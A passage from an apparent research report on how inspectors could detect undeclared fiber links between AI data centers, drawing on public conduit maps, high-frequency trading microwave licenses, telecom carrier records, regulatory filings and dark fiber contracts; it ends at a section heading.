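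Conduits are easier to find because providers share them. The eleven providers that the researchers added in the third step had 1,153 links in total but contributed only 30 new conduits, because most of their fiber was in conduits already on the map. An inspector with accurate maps from a handful of large carriers would therefore know where most long-haul fiber runs, including fiber that belongs to companies that publish no maps.

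The paths are also fairly predictable. Durairajan and colleagues compared their map with national maps of transport routes and found that most conduits ran beside roads and fewer ran beside railways. Some of the exceptions, such as the conduit from Anaheim to Las Vegas, followed pipelines. An inspector's list of corridors between two declared sites should therefore include pipelines as well as roads and railways.

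But if nearly every conduit has several users, finding one between two AI sites reveals almost nothing about whether the sites are connected.

### Finding the users of a conduit

The researchers' check shows how incomplete the list of a conduit's users can be. They overlaid the map with 4.9 million traceroutes, which are records of the routers a message passes through as it crosses the internet. Public records had put 18 providers in the conduit between Portland and Seattle, and the names and locations of the routers suggested that another 13 used it. If all 13 did, the records had identified only 58% of the users.

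This comparison slightly understates how much the records can reveal. The study covered 20 providers, so at least 11 of the additional 13 must have been companies outside its intended scope, and a researcher who searched for their names might have found some of them. But the check also overstates how complete the records are, because traceroutes detect only networks that carry internet traffic and would miss a private link between two AI sites.

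Public records are much better for locating conduits than for identifying who uses them, probably because authorities keep the records for other purposes. A highway department needs to know where a conduit is so that its crews don't hit it, and whom to call if they do. It has little use for a list of the companies whose data passes through the conduit.

Even the locations are less certain than they appear on the map. Bozkurt, Aqeel and colleagues (2018), in *Dissecting Latency in the Internet's Fiber Infrastructure*, obtained the underlying data and found that the paths of 31 links, about 6% of the total, were unknown. These links were all long, so they made up a third of the network's length. Viewed separately, 8 of the 20 providers' networks were in disconnected pieces, which suggests that conduits were missing or that the map did not list all their users. Many link lengths on the map closely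 matched cable lengths from actual networks, but many others differed significantly, partly because some pairs of cities have more than one route between them.

The map's gaps on long routes may matter less to an AI inspector than its poor coverage of short ones. About two-thirds of the conduits are longer than 100 kilometers, whereas Papavasileiou and colleagues found distances of 10 to 100 kilometers best for joint training. For sites that close together, *Characteristics of Metro Fiber Deployments in the US*, by Mani, Nance Hall and colleagues, is a better source. It uses maps of 204 city networks with about 505,000 miles of fiber routes, nearly all of them along roads. Most of the maps came from the providers' own websites, and there was no independent total to compare them with, so a cable that its owner left off the website would probably be missing from the study too.

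Buying a commercial map may not solve the problem. Durairajan and colleagues found that commercial maps typically covered five to seven national providers and closely resembled their own map, but the researchers could not establish where the sellers got their information. If the sellers used the same public records, the similarity is not independent confirmation that the maps are accurate.

Later projects cover more of the world but rely more on guesswork. Anderson, Salamatian and colleagues (2022) combined several public databases into *iGDB*, a map of the global internet. Because outsiders do not know the exact cable paths, they drew 8,323 overland paths along the shortest available rights-of-way. This approach is reasonable for studying internet traffic but nearly circular for verification, since the map shows where a cable would probably go if there were one.

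*The Effect of the Network in Cutting Carbon for Geo-shifted Workloads* (2025) uses that database to estimate the fiber paths between pairs of cloud computing regions, a task quite close to an inspector's. Many of these regions are far from the major cities where networks meet, so the researchers connected them to the nearest fiber by hand. They also had to assume that cloud companies' cables often share conduits with everyone else's. They therefore had the least data for the stretch nearest the data center, where an inspector would most want evidence.

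This had not improved much as of October 2026. *Disjoint in Name Only* (Sahoo and Acharya, 2026) reports that complete data on physical paths are still unavailable outside the carriers and that reconstructed maps inherit the errors of every step used to make them. It also tests whether internet routing data could fill part of the gap, since two networks that depend on the same damaged cable might both withdraw routes within the same minute. This never happened in the twelve cases where documented cable damage made it plausible. Same-minute withdrawals did appear 44% of the time in data with randomly shuffled timing, so an inspector who used this signal would get mostly false alarms.

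### Access in other countries

Durairajan and colleagues argued that anyone could repeat their work in a country with similar records. They also mentioned that American regulators had cited Germany as an example because it was systematically mapping its conduits and rights-of-way. An official map like that would make a four-year search unnecessary.

The European Union's Gigabit Infrastructure Act of 2024 gives telecom operators that want to build networks a right to information about existing ducts and poles, including their location and current use, through a single information point in each country. It has similar rules for planned construction. The general public does not have this right, and governments can restrict sensitive information. The law also excludes cables and dark fiber from its definition of physical infrastructure, so an inspector with full access could find a duct between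 two sites fairly quickly but would still have to ask its owner what was inside.

In England, utilities and road authorities arrange street works through a government service called Street Manager, which publishes data on who plans to dig and when. The National Underground Asset Register, a map of existing pipes and cables, is open only to approved users. Inspectors who could combine these two sources with British tax returns on lit fiber would know when a route was built and when it was first used. American records usually don't provide both dates.

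China probably has extensive records that outsiders cannot search. In 2014, its State Council told cities to survey their underground pipes and cables, including telecom lines, and to build information systems for them by the end of 2015. A few state-owned carriers also own most of the country's long-distance fiber, so the authorities would have few companies to ask. A complete register could be more useful than the InterTubes map, but inspectors would depend on the government they were checking to give them accurate extracts. American records are much messier, but a foreign inspector can compare files from a county, a state agency and a lawsuit without asking the federal government.

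Elsewhere, researchers often have little beyond what companies choose to publish. *Robustness Analysis of Australia's Internet Using a Multilayer Network Model* (2026) uses public maps from providers that serve 92.5% of the Australian market, and notes that the maps' accuracy varies significantly. Its model keeps mainly the state capitals and important regional towns, so it is too coarse to trace a cable to a particular building.

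### Where the paper trail breaks

The name on a permit is often not the name an inspector would search for. Facebook, now Meta, announced that it was building long-haul fiber between its data centers in Ohio, Virginia and North Carolina (Facebook, *Groundbreaking event for our newest long-haul fiber route*). A subsidiary called Middle Mile Infrastructure built the West Virginia part (AP, *Groundbreaking held on Facebook plan to expand W.Va. broadband internet*), and a search for "Facebook" could easily miss permits in the subsidiary's name. Contractors can also apply under their own names. The files sometimes contain clues. For example, the contact address on the Net-Lec permit belongs to a company called Nsight. An agreement could make relevant permits easier to find by requiring site owners to list their subsidiaries and the firms that build for them.

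Scattered records are a bigger obstacle on long routes. A route from Mount Pleasant to Atlanta would cross several states and probably dozens of counties. Each state has its own right-of-way laws, and the type of local body in charge also varies. In Mount Pleasant, the village, the county and the state each issue permits for their own roads. Fiber work inside a utility easement, a strip of land set aside for pipes and cables, needs no village permit. The county's online map does not show these easements, and anyone who wants their detailed locations has to ask the county's Register of Deeds, according to the Village of Mount Pleasant.

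Companies also have reasons to keep their maps private. Anderson and colleagues found that many providers consider it a security risk to reveal the exact paths of their cables, and Mani and colleagues add that providers worry about competitors. Published information may become scarcer, since Anderson and colleagues expected providers to reveal less about the locations of their facilities as political pressure on them grew. Inspectors could be given confidential access to the maps instead, but they would have to protect them carefully because a collection of such maps would show a saboteur where to cut.

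Fiber on existing power lines can leave fewer public records than buried fiber. The electric company already has the poles or towers, usually has the right to use the land under them, and keeps the agreements about who may attach a cable. Net-Lec's overhead cable appears in a state file because it ran along a highway, but a high-voltage line across open country may touch public roads only where it crosses them. An inspector with the authority to do so could still request the contract with the electric company.

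The largest gap in these records is probably cable added to existing conduit. Meta's *Building the Backbone of AI* (2026) describes how the company is connecting AI buildings a few kilometers apart in New Albany, Ohio. Meta obtained permits for all 36 conduits at the start, put cables in some and left the others empty for later. Each conduit contains 14 smaller tubes, so one round of permits covers 504 places to put a cable. These permits are easy to notice because the trench is up to 20 feet deep and the city had to let Meta cut through a lane of traffic. But they show only how much space Meta has, not when it fills that space or what the cables connect.

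Some authorities would also record the later cables. Wisconsin's permit form, for example, has a box for placing cable in existing conduit. Where no rule requires a permit for this, the newest permit for a route may be the one for the original trench, which could be more than 20 years old.

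## High-frequency trading networks mapped from radio licenses

Outside researchers have mapped private long-distance networks that high-frequency traders wanted to keep secret. These traders are firms whose computers react to price changes within thousandths of a second, and their networks were chains of radio towers between Chicago and New Jersey. The researchers worked mostly from public radio licenses. They could often trace one company's connection from end to end, which the InterTubes researchers could rarely do for the users of a conduit.

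### Why the towers needed licenses

At a data center in Aurora, Illinois, the Chicago Mercantile Exchange runs a market in futures, contracts whose prices track the stock market. The main American stock exchanges have their computers in New Jersey. Prices tend to move in Aurora first, so a trader in New Jersey who learns of a change before everyone else can profit from it.

In early 2010, the fastest fiber let New Jersey traders respond 7.25 to 7.95 milliseconds after a price change in Chicago (Laughlin, Aguirre and Grundfest, 2013, *Information Transmission Between Financial Markets in Chicago and New York*). That August, Spread Networks opened a shorter fiber route that cut the delay to about 6.65 milliseconds, at a reported cost of about $300 million. Fiber could not get much faster, because light travels through glass at only about two-thirds of its speed in air. Microwaves, a type of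 radio wave, travel through air at almost the speed of light and could in theory cover the distance in 3.93 milliseconds. Traders therefore built chains of towers, usually 30 to 60 kilometers apart, with dishes that relay the signal from one to the next.

Anyone who operates a microwave link on licensed frequencies in the United States must file its details with the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which publishes them. Radyn's *Locations for Microwave License WQVE922* reproduces one of these filings, which gives the coordinates of a transmitter mounted 205 feet up a tower in Warwick, New York, and of three receiving sites. One receiving site is in Mahwah, New Jersey, where the New York Stock Exchange has its data center. A complete route to New Jersey needed dozens of filings, and sometimes more than 200.

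### Rebuilding the chains

Bhattacherjee, Aqeel and colleagues (2020), in *A Bird's Eye View of the World's Fastest Networks*, wrote software to reconstruct the networks from license records on the FCC's website. They began with every license within 10 kilometers of the Chicago exchange's data center and kept those for private business links between fixed points, which left 57 companies.

The researchers then removed every company with fewer than 11 license filings, which left 29. The New Jersey data centers are more than 1,100 kilometers away, so a chain of 10 or fewer towers would need hops of over 100 kilometers, which are too long to work efficiently.

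For each of these companies, the software collected the licenses that were active on the chosen date and joined any two links that shared a tower. The licenses do not cover the short fiber cables between the last towers and the data centers, so the researchers assumed that a data center could have a straight cable to any tower within 50 kilometers. The software then looked for the fastest path through each network.

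On April 1, 2020, nine companies had a complete chain of radio towers from the Chicago exchange to a trading data center in Secaucus, New Jersey, 1,186 kilometers away. The chains had between 22 and 74 towers. The fastest had an estimated delay of 3.962 milliseconds, less than 0.01 milliseconds above the theoretical minimum.

Judging by the licenses, an inspector who suspected all 57 companies with a license near one endpoint would have been wrong about roughly five in six of them. Requiring a continuous chain of licensed links to the other endpoint removed most of these false alarms.

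The software could also reconstruct the networks as they were on past dates, because licenses state when the FCC granted them and when they ended. National Tower Company, for example, acquired many licenses in 2013, completed a chain, canceled 71 licenses in 2017 and 2018, and then disappeared. A record like this would help an inspector establish when a link could have started operating.

The study does not show what share of the networks the method finds, because there was no complete list to compare with. Laughlin and colleagues offer a rough indication from 2012. They reconstructed 15 complete routes and estimated that about 20 groups were building or operating one. However, some of the other groups were still applying for licenses, and the estimate came partly from the same FCC records.

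### Shell names and split filings

It was often hard to tell from the names on the licenses who used the networks. Laughlin and colleagues found that the license holder was usually a company set up to hide the user's identity. Bhattacherjee and colleagues found hints that Jefferson Microwave, Pierce Broadband and Webline Holdings were connected to well-known network providers. But they had no such hints for some other companies and could not easily verify the hints they had, so they used the names in the FCC records throughout.

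A shell name does not hide a link if one company holds all the licenses, because the chain still connects the same two places. Splitting the licenses among several companies is a bigger problem. Bhattacherjee and colleagues warn that their software would treat such a network as two separate ones. The software could also miss part of the network, since a company with no license near Chicago would not appear in the first search, and one with only ten filings would not pass the second test.

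Laughlin and colleagues found an 81-hop route whose licenses were split among three companies: Thought Transmissions, Fundamental Broadcasting and Comprehensive Wireless. The 2020 map also has a few links that connect to nothing, possibly because the rest of the chain is licensed under another name.

Joining all links that share a tower, regardless of who holds the licenses, would reconnect networks that are split across licensees. It would also create false networks, because competitors often rent space on the same tower. Bhattacherjee and colleagues suggest looking for companies whose links form a complete chain when combined, and comparing details such as the email addresses on their filings.

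Shell names also make it hard to follow an owner over time. Only three of the 15 names on the 2012 list are also among the nine on the 2020 list. One of the missing names is World Class Wireless, which the blogger Alexandre Laumonier identified as Jump Trading. The two lists do not show whether Jump gave up its route or continued under another name.

The method also misses links on frequencies that need no license. Bhattacherjee and colleagues considered these unlikely on such a crowded route, but they might be more common elsewhere.

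### Market data as independent evidence

A license does not prove that a link is working, so Laughlin and colleagues looked for the networks' effects on trading. On 558 trading days between April 2010 and August 2012, they tracked each change in the price of a stock-index futures contract in Chicago. They then measured how soon traders in New Jersey reacted by buying, selling or changing their orders for a fund that follows the same index.

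The first reactions came after 6 to 7 milliseconds in the fall of 2010 and after 3 to 4 milliseconds in August 2012. The best fiber took at least 6.55 milliseconds, so the faster reactions in 2012 are strong evidence that some of the licensed networks were operating.

However, by 2012 some reactions came in less than 3.93 milliseconds, sooner than any signal from Chicago could have arrived. The researchers suggest that some programs were predicting price changes, or that firms were coordinating their orders in both places in advance. Part of the apparent gain in speed may therefore not have come from radio. The data also combine the reactions of all traders, so they cannot show which networks were working.

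AI sites produce no comparable public data. Two sites that train a model together exchange updates at regular intervals, which might cause matching dips in their electricity use. An inspector would need very detailed power records to check for these dips.

### Evidence from the towers

The anthropologist Laumonier investigated trading networks in Belgium, where radio regulators publish much less than the FCC. Laumonier's *HFT in my backyard* describes piecing together parts of the routes from scattered official files, then visiting towers to photograph the dishes. Two of the files showed that Jump had added a third dish to a tower in Hannut between February 2012 and February 2013. Laumonier also found that Jump shared its network with at least two other companies, which a photograph of the dishes would not have revealed.

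Site visits are useful in the United States too, because licenses and equipment do not always match. Van Valzah (2018), in *Shortwave Trading*, searched FCC records for experimental shortwave stations within 100 miles of the Chicago exchange. Traders were apparently using shortwave radio, which can cross oceans, to reach Europe. Of the nine results, two were bogus, four had no shortwave antennas and three were real. One of the real sites also had a microwave dish for which Van Valzah had not yet found a license. Van Valzah took GPS readings near the tower and worked out that the dish pointed toward the exchange, about 16 miles away. Nine results are too few for a reliable error rate, but they suggest that an inspector should visit a site before accusing its owner.

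Local planning disputes can also reveal a tower. WVPE's *Proposed Clay Township 275-foot tower faces push back from residents* (2025) reported that residents of the Indiana township objected to a tower for sending trading data between Chicago and New York. They were worried about its strobe light and their home values.

Planning files can contain enough detail to trace a hop without the FCC's records. In LaPorte County, Indiana, Iron Mountain Towers' *Cover Letter and Statement of Need* (2026) described the user of a proposed 440-foot tower only as a private, FCC-licensed network. Six months later, the applicant's consultant, Isotrope, told the county in its *Review of Petition for Special Exception* (2026) that the tower would have two dishes, pointing east and west, and would relay signals between the south side of Chicago and South Bend. Neither document names the user or explains the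 network's purpose.

### How much of the method works for fiber

A fiber link between declared sites also has known endpoints and a continuous path, and a long link has equipment at fixed points along it. Laughlin and colleagues counted about 190,000 towers in the FCC's national database, but only about 19,000 in the strip of land between Chicago and New Jersey, and about 490 in the trading networks.

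The minimum of 11 filings has a counterpart for fiber. A 700-mile fiber route needs about 13 amplifier huts, so permits for only two or three would not be enough for a complete route. This test does not work for links too short to need huts.

The main difference is that owners of fiber on land do not need a public license for every stretch. The FCC has to know where radio transmitters are because their signals can interfere with each other. Light in one fiber strand does not disturb light in another, so regulators don't have that reason to register each connection. Sea cables often need licenses, but usually only where they come ashore. On land, a single missing permit or deed could leave a gap in the documented route.

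Trading routes are also easier to predict because traders need the shortest possible path. Laughlin and colleagues calculated that a 1,200-kilometer route can stray only about 70 kilometers from the straight line without adding more than 10 kilometers to its length. An AI link can take a much longer detour, because an extra 100 kilometers of fiber adds half a millisecond to an exchange of updates that takes about 200 milliseconds in Epoch AI's design. Inspectors would therefore have to search a wider area for AI links, and with less complete records.

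The success of the trading studies is thus weak evidence that outsiders could find an undeclared fiber link from public records alone. It is stronger evidence of what inspectors could do if an agreement gave them a similar register of fiber connections.

### Radio as a substitute for fiber

Microwave links carry far too little data for a large training run, so the owner of two AI sites could not use them to avoid laying or leasing fiber. Private networks in the United States mostly use narrow channels that carry about 140 to 190 megabits per second each. The 15 networks from 2012 had a combined capacity of about 3.4 gigabits per second. One fiber pair with Meta's equipment carries about 15,000 times as much.

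Traders need so little capacity because their messages are tiny. Laughlin and colleagues estimated that the price changes they studied carried only about one bit of information per second. The 16-terabit training update for a one-trillion-parameter model crosses one fiber pair in about 0.3 seconds, but would take almost 80 minutes on all 15 networks combined. Over shortwave at 5 kilobits per second, which is within the range Van Valzah gives, it would take about a century.

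Radios have improved since 2012, but even with 100 times the capacity, the 15 networks together would carry less than half as much data as one of Meta's 800-gigabit wavelengths. An owner could build more chains in parallel, but each would need more dishes and probably more licenses, which would make the link easier to find.

Radio is more plausible for the low-communication training methods that Kryś and colleagues describe. If two sites normally exchanged that update every five seconds, cutting the traffic 500-fold would reduce the average to about 6.4 gigabits per second. That is nearly twice the combined capacity of the 2012 networks, though newer radios might carry it over short distances. But an ordinary internet connection could also carry it, so the owner would have little reason to build a conspicuous chain of towers.

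## Telecom carrier records and regulatory filings

A telecom carrier usually knows which customers rent a connection between two data centers, because it bills them and repairs their lines. Regulators receive only a small part of this information. An inspector looking for an undeclared link would therefore learn much more from a carrier's own records than from its regulatory filings.

### What a carrier knows about its network

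A carrier's basic record is its inventory, a database of everything it owns or rents. For each cable, it lists the strands, where each one goes, and who uses it. If the carrier supplies the light, the inventory also lists the wavelengths on each strand and the equipment at both ends. It should also include the carrier's cross-connects. A cross-connect is a short cable in a meet-me room that joins a tenant's equipment to a carrier's, as Compute Law Blog explains.

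Other systems hold the orders, invoices and repair tickets. Monitoring software records the light strength and error count on each connection, usually every few minutes. A connection that a customer rents between two points is called a circuit. It normally has an identification number that appears in all of these systems, so an inspector who finds the number in one can look it up in the others.

A carrier knows much less about dark fiber. It knows which strands a customer has leased and where they end, but it may not know how much data the customer's equipment sends through them.

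### The records from one wavelength order

Suppose a company orders an 800-gigabit wavelength between its data centers in two towns 50 kilometers apart. KT, a South Korean carrier, already sells 800-gigabit lines between AI data centers and designs the route and equipment for each customer, according to the IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog's *KT’s 800 Gbps “AI-Dedicated Lines” for AI Data-Center Interconnects*. Such an order would typically create the following records.

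| Record | Who holds it | Names both ends? | What else it shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quote | Carrier, customer | Yes | When the customer first asked |
| Signed order | Carrier, customer | Yes | Capacity, start date, length of contract |
| Circuit design | Carrier | Yes | Every strand, wavelength and port on the path |
| Technicians' work orders | Carrier, contractors | Usually one | Equipment installed, dates of visits |
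| Permission for a cross-connect | Carrier, customer, data center operator | One | The port where the two companies' cables meet |
| Cross-connect order and invoice | Data center operator, whoever ordered it | One | Installation date, monthly charge |
| Acceptance test | Carrier, often customer | Yes | Error rate, signal delay |
| Monitoring logs | Carrier | Through the circuit number | When the link was working |
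| Invoices | Carrier, customer | Often | Price, months of service |
| Repair tickets | Carrier, repair crew | Usually | Place and time of a fault, other circuits affected |
| Disconnection order | Carrier, customer | Yes | When service ended |

An inspector can use the acceptance test to check the design. If the cable's path is 60 kilometers long, a signal takes about 0.6 milliseconds to travel there and back. A much longer delay would suggest that the circuit follows a different route or ends somewhere else.

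A customer that buys capacity by the wavelength leaves more records as the link grows, because each wavelength needs its own design, ports and monitoring, even if the customer orders them all at once. One 800-gigabit wavelength would take 20 seconds to carry the 16-terabit update for a one-trillion-parameter model, so a company that exchanged updates every few seconds would need many wavelengths. However, a customer that leases a dark fiber pair can add 64 wavelengths without telling the carrier.

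Sometimes no single order names both sites. Carriers often rent part of a route from each other, and each may know only its own part. Customers also commonly buy separate circuits from their sites to the same exchange building and join them there. An inspector would then have to compare several carriers' records to find circuits that share a customer and a building. The exchange building's cross-connect records could show whether the customer had joined them.

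### What regulators receive

Regulators mostly collect network data to judge competition or to find homes without broadband. The table shows that little of this data describes links between particular buildings.

| Collection | What companies report | Does dark fiber count? | Who can see it |
|---|---|---|---|
| FCC business-line collection (data for 2013) | Buildings, individual circuits, fiber routes | Yes, but without billing data | The FCC; approved outside lawyers and consultants, except for the route maps |
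| FCC land-circuit reports (ended by a 2017 rule) | Worldwide total of international circuits | No sign that it did | The public, as totals |
| FCC Broadband Data Collection | Places where mass-market internet service is available | No | The public |
| EU broadband surveys | Reach of broadband networks | Not as such | National regulators; the public in part |
| China's telecom statistics | Length of fiber cable | Probably, as part of the cable | The public, as national totals |
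| ITU map of land networks | Routes and nodes, sometimes capacity and strands | Possibly, in the strand count | The public in part; registered users |

### The FCC's collection on business lines

The closest American precedent for what an AI inspector would need is the FCC's one-time collection of 2013 data on special access, the dedicated lines that businesses rent between fixed points. The FCC wanted to know where the larger traditional phone companies faced competition, so the collection covered the areas they served. *Instructions for Data Collection for Special Access Proceeding* (2014) required carriers to report every circuit they had billed separately, for every month of 2013. An average response would take an estimated 134 hours.

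Each billing entry listed a customer number, a circuit number and the circuit's capacity. If a charge related to one end of a circuit, the entry also listed a number for the building there. A circuit between two customers' buildings could therefore appear as two entries with the same circuit number but different building numbers. Other tables gave the customer's name and the buildings' addresses. With such data for AI sites, an inspector could use a single search to find every separately billed circuit that ran directly between two declared sites.

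The fiber maps were less informative. They showed routes that a company owned or held under an IRU, but not the number of strands or their capacity. Companies could leave out long-haul connections between their service territories, such as Los Angeles to New York. Traditional phone companies did not have to submit a map. The maps would be most useful for finding paths within a metropolitan area, where two sites might be close enough to train a model together efficiently.

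Under the FCC's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs) Special Access Data Collection* (2014), unlit fiber to a customer's building counted as a connection, and its owner could report the capacity as zero. But an owner that had leased all its strands to a building under an IRU was supposed to leave that connection out, presumably because the lessee would report it. If the lessee did not have to file, the connection might not appear in anyone's list of buildings. The FCC also excused cable companies from reporting some idle lines, over the objection of Commissioner Ajit Pai (Broadcasting & Cable's *Cable Get Some Concessions In Special Access Order*).

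The FCC masked customers' names in the results and showed confidential filings only to outside lawyers and consultants who took no part in their clients' competitive decisions. It withheld the fiber maps even from them, citing risks to critical infrastructure, and instead provided a list of the census blocks that contained competing fiber. Fierce Network reported that AT&T objected and asked the agency to give the companies in the proceeding access to the maps. Foreign inspectors would probably meet even more resistance unless an agreement guaranteed them access.

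### The FCC's other reports

The FCC's circuit reports covered only connections between the United States and other countries, so they excluded links between two American sites. For land circuits, each company reported one worldwide total. The FCC published the 2015 figures in units of 64 kilobits per second, about enough for one phone call. One 800-gigabit-per-second wavelength equals 12.5 million of these units.

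The FCC's *Reporting Requirements for U.S. Providers of International Services* (2017) ended the collection of land and satellite totals because the agency used them only to calculate fees. Reporting them had taken the whole industry about 47 hours a year. The agency kept the annual reports that companies still have to file on undersea cables, partly because neither it nor the Department of Homeland Security could find another source for who held the capacity. If that information is not for sale for a few dozen undersea cables, an inspector probably can't buy it for thousands of land routes.

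The FCC's current Broadband Data Collection produces a detailed public map of where people can buy ordinary internet service, but companies do not have to report business connections designed for a particular customer. The cable industry's trade association had argued that data on business broadband could reveal competitively sensitive information (Next TV's *NCTA to FCC*). A location where only enterprise-grade service is available can appear in the underlying list of buildings, but broadband companies do not have to report on it, according to the FCC's *How to Format a Bulk Fabric Challenge*.

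An older form, Form 477, counts internet subscriptions. It included customized connections until the FCC voted to remove them in its *Sixth Report and Order and Fifth Further Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026). This change matters little for finding links between AI sites, because the form covered only connections to the internet, and a private line between two data centers need not touch the internet. The form's rules treat dark fiber that a company leases for its network as part of the company's own facilities (CustomsMobile), but the form does not count strands.

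### Europe, China and the ITU map

The EU's 2018 Electronic Communications Code requires national authorities to survey the reach of broadband networks at least every three years. Like the American map, these surveys mainly cover service to customers. The law also lets regulators demand other information from network operators, which could include records of strands and circuits. But regulators can use this power only for purposes set out in telecom law, and checking an AI agreement is probably not one of them, so European governments might need new legislation to collect the data.

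China's Telecommunications Regulations give its industry ministry authority over planning for both public and private telecom networks, and large projects of either kind need its consent. The ministry may therefore have files on the kinds of private links that American regulators would never hear about. But it publishes only national totals for fiber cable length, so outsiders cannot judge how complete those files are.

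The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency for telecommunications, maps land networks around the world. Its map shows data centers and fiber links that are in operation, under construction or planned. In a 2011 trial, the ITU used only public information to map 19 operators' networks in 13 countries, about 187,000 route kilometers in total. It later sent operators formal requests for data, although it found that on average 25% to 40% of what it needed was already public.

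The ITU's map could be most useful in countries that have no good map of their own. The ITU asks for network capacity and the number of strands in a cable, which few public maps show. It also gives each link a traffic-light rating to show whether the information has been validated, and an operator must give permission before validated information becomes public. But the ITU depends on what operators are willing to provide, and an operator hiding a link would be unlikely to report it.

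### Private networks outside carrier regulation

The largest gap in regulators' data is probably private networks, which companies run for their own use. American law defines a telecommunications carrier as a company that offers service to the public for a fee. A company that connects its own data centers over its own fiber is not offering such a service, so it may not be a carrier and may have to report very little. Microsoft built or acquired some of the cables in its AI WAN, so this network, one of the largest known between AI sites, may be mostly missing from carrier filings.

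The special access collection covered some private networks. The FCC warned that a company might have to file even if it used a private fiber network only to connect its own facilities. The form also had a field for capacity that the filer used internally. But business customers whose only role was to provide an information service did not have to file as purchasers, and neither did anyone who had spent less than $5 million on dedicated lines in 2013. A cloud company might have qualified for the first exemption. Purchasers that did file mostly reported total spending, which would not show where their circuits ran.

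The owner of a leased strand does not have to be a carrier either. Electric utilities have thousands of miles of fiber along their transmission lines, and Salander and Zankel's *Real Estate and Commercial Strategies for Monetizing Dark Fiber* advises utilities on leasing it while keeping their legal status as utilities. Inside data centers, most cross-connect agreements are private contracts. When neither party is a carrier, ordinary contract law governs the terms, according to Compute Law Blog's *Peering and network design agreements for AI data centers*.

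A private network still needs an inventory and monitoring logs so its engineers can find faults, but these records belong to the company under inspection. Outsiders are likely to have only fragments, such as a lease, a construction contract or a repair crew's tickets. Britain's tax on lit fiber is a partial exception, because it also applies to companies that are not carriers. American inspectors would need a law or an agreement that applied to anyone who owned or used fiber between declared sites.

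### Checking records against each other

Auditors with access to a carrier could look for undeclared links by comparing records that different departments keep for different reasons. They would start with the cables that enter two declared sites and trace each strand through the inventory. Each strand or wavelength in use should have a paying customer or a documented internal purpose. Equipment logs should show activity only on connections the inventory lists as active.

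Suppose a cable between two sites has 864 strands. The inventory lists 288 as in use, and the invoices account for all 288, but tests find light in 300. The other 12 might carry the carrier's own traffic, belong to a customer whose service should have ended, or form an undeclared link. WhiteFiber connects its two data centers with 12 strands, so a discrepancy of about 1% of the cable would be worth investigating.

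Logs alone may not reveal these strands, because the carrier's equipment does not monitor light that a dark fiber customer sends. A technician can check with a handheld detector, which bends the fiber slightly and senses the light that escapes. The detector shows that a strand is in use, but auditors would have to inspect the equipment at the ends of the fiber to learn how much data it carries.

Auditors should also compare the carrier's records with those of other companies. A customer's payments should match the carrier's invoices, and the data center operator should have a record of a cross-connect for each circuit that enters through its meet-me room. If a carrier left a circuit out of the inventory it gave to auditors, the data center operator might still have billed someone for its cross-connect.

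Most discrepancies will probably be innocent, because carriers' records contain many gaps. The FCC let companies enter "unknown" if they could not reasonably identify who supplied their IRU connections. It also let them enter the year 1000 if they did not know when they first connected to another network at a particular point. Similar gaps would cause many false alarms for auditors, and each could require a site visit.

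A random sample would reduce the work but would probably miss a single hidden link. To estimate when carriers had first connected their customers' buildings, the FCC planned to sample about 1,600 of an estimated 200,000 locations, plus the four nearest to each. The main sample was large enough to estimate national percentages to within 2.5 points, but any particular building had less than a 1% chance of being in it, and at most about a 4% chance with the neighbors included. Auditors would do better to check every strand near the declared sites and use random samples to estimate how accurate the rest of the carrier's records are.

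### How far to trust a carrier

A carrier's records are most valuable when the carrier has no stake in hiding the link. A cooperative carrier can explain odd entries, give auditors direct access to its systems and send technicians to check. But it may need legal permission to disclose its customers' data, and it may be reluctant to upset them.

An unwilling carrier that is legally required to hand over records may interpret the request narrowly or supply an edited copy. The working records are harder to falsify than the copy, because repair crews and billing staff rely on them every day. Auditors should therefore take data directly from the equipment where they can, and ask for past versions of the inventory.

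Penalties may help, but the usual fines are small compared with the cost of a large AI site. In the special access collection, the FCC could fine a company up to $160,000 per violation or per day, with a maximum of $1.575 million for a continuing violation. A company official also had to certify each filing by name and could go to prison for a false statement, which may be a stronger deterrent.

The value of a state-owned carrier's records depends on who is hiding the link. If a private AI company is deceiving its own government, the carrier has little reason to help the company, and the government can order a full search. If the government is hiding the link, it can tell every carrier what to show inspectors. Matching records from two state-owned carriers would then be weak evidence that no link exists, because the same government could have edited both. Inspectors would need evidence that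 the government does not control, or the right to test the fiber and equipment themselves.

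## Dark fiber leases and commercial route maps

A dark fiber contract usually names the customer and identifies the strands and the places they connect, so a single contract could show an inspector that two AI sites are linked. Few are public, so outsiders mostly rely on press releases, securities filings and commercial maps, which often give the cities at each end of a route but rarely the buildings or the number of strands a customer uses.

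### How owners sell dark fiber

Most customers get dark fiber through a lease or an indefeasible right of use (IRU). A lease often lasts five years or less, and the customer pays monthly or yearly. An IRU often lasts 20 to 30 years, according to Compute Law Blog's *Dark fiber and long-term fiber agreements for AI data centers*. The buyer pays a large sum up front, often half at signing and half after the fiber passes its tests. The seller remains the legal owner, but a well-drafted IRU lets the buyer keep using the strands even if the seller goes bankrupt.

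A lease produces regular invoices, but an indefeasible right of use (IRU) bought in 2010 may have required two large payments at the start and only maintenance charges since. An auditor who checked only recent invoices could mistake it for a minor expense. Companies usually record an IRU as an asset and a lease as an operating cost, so auditors would need to search both sets of accounts. Because an IRU can run for decades, they would also need to ask for every contract still in force, including those older than the AI sites.

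Long-haul customers typically bought 8 to 12 strands before the AI boom, and the largest cloud companies now routinely order 12 to 48 pairs (24 to 96 strands) on a route, according to figures that Compute Law Blog takes from the technology writer Om Malik. An order for the 12 strands between WhiteFibre's two data centers would therefore not look unusual to a carrier.

The seller normally holds the rights to the land and repairs the cable. Verizon's standard terms, *Dark Fiber* (2022), make Verizon responsible for obtaining and keeping the rights it needs to build and maintain the fiber. Permits for such a route are therefore likely to name Verizon, not the customer.

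On a long route, the customer also needs somewhere to put amplifiers. One IRU on Law Insider, a website that collects contracts, reserves space for the customer in the seller's amplifier buildings but excludes the electronic equipment from the sale. The seller would know which buildings the customer uses and perhaps how much electricity its equipment draws.

Once the customer lights the strands, the seller generally can't determine how many wavelengths they carry, but it can still tell an inspector when the strands passed their tests and when crews repaired them.

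A carrier knows much more about a managed optical fiber network than about dark fiber, because it builds and runs the managed network, including the equipment, for a single customer. Lightwave's *Aureon targets hyperscaler AI opportunities with multi-carrier 100 Tbps route* reports that several equipment makers promote this model as an alternative to dark fiber. If the model becomes common, inspectors will be able to get capacity figures from more carriers.

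### Subleases, swaps and resale

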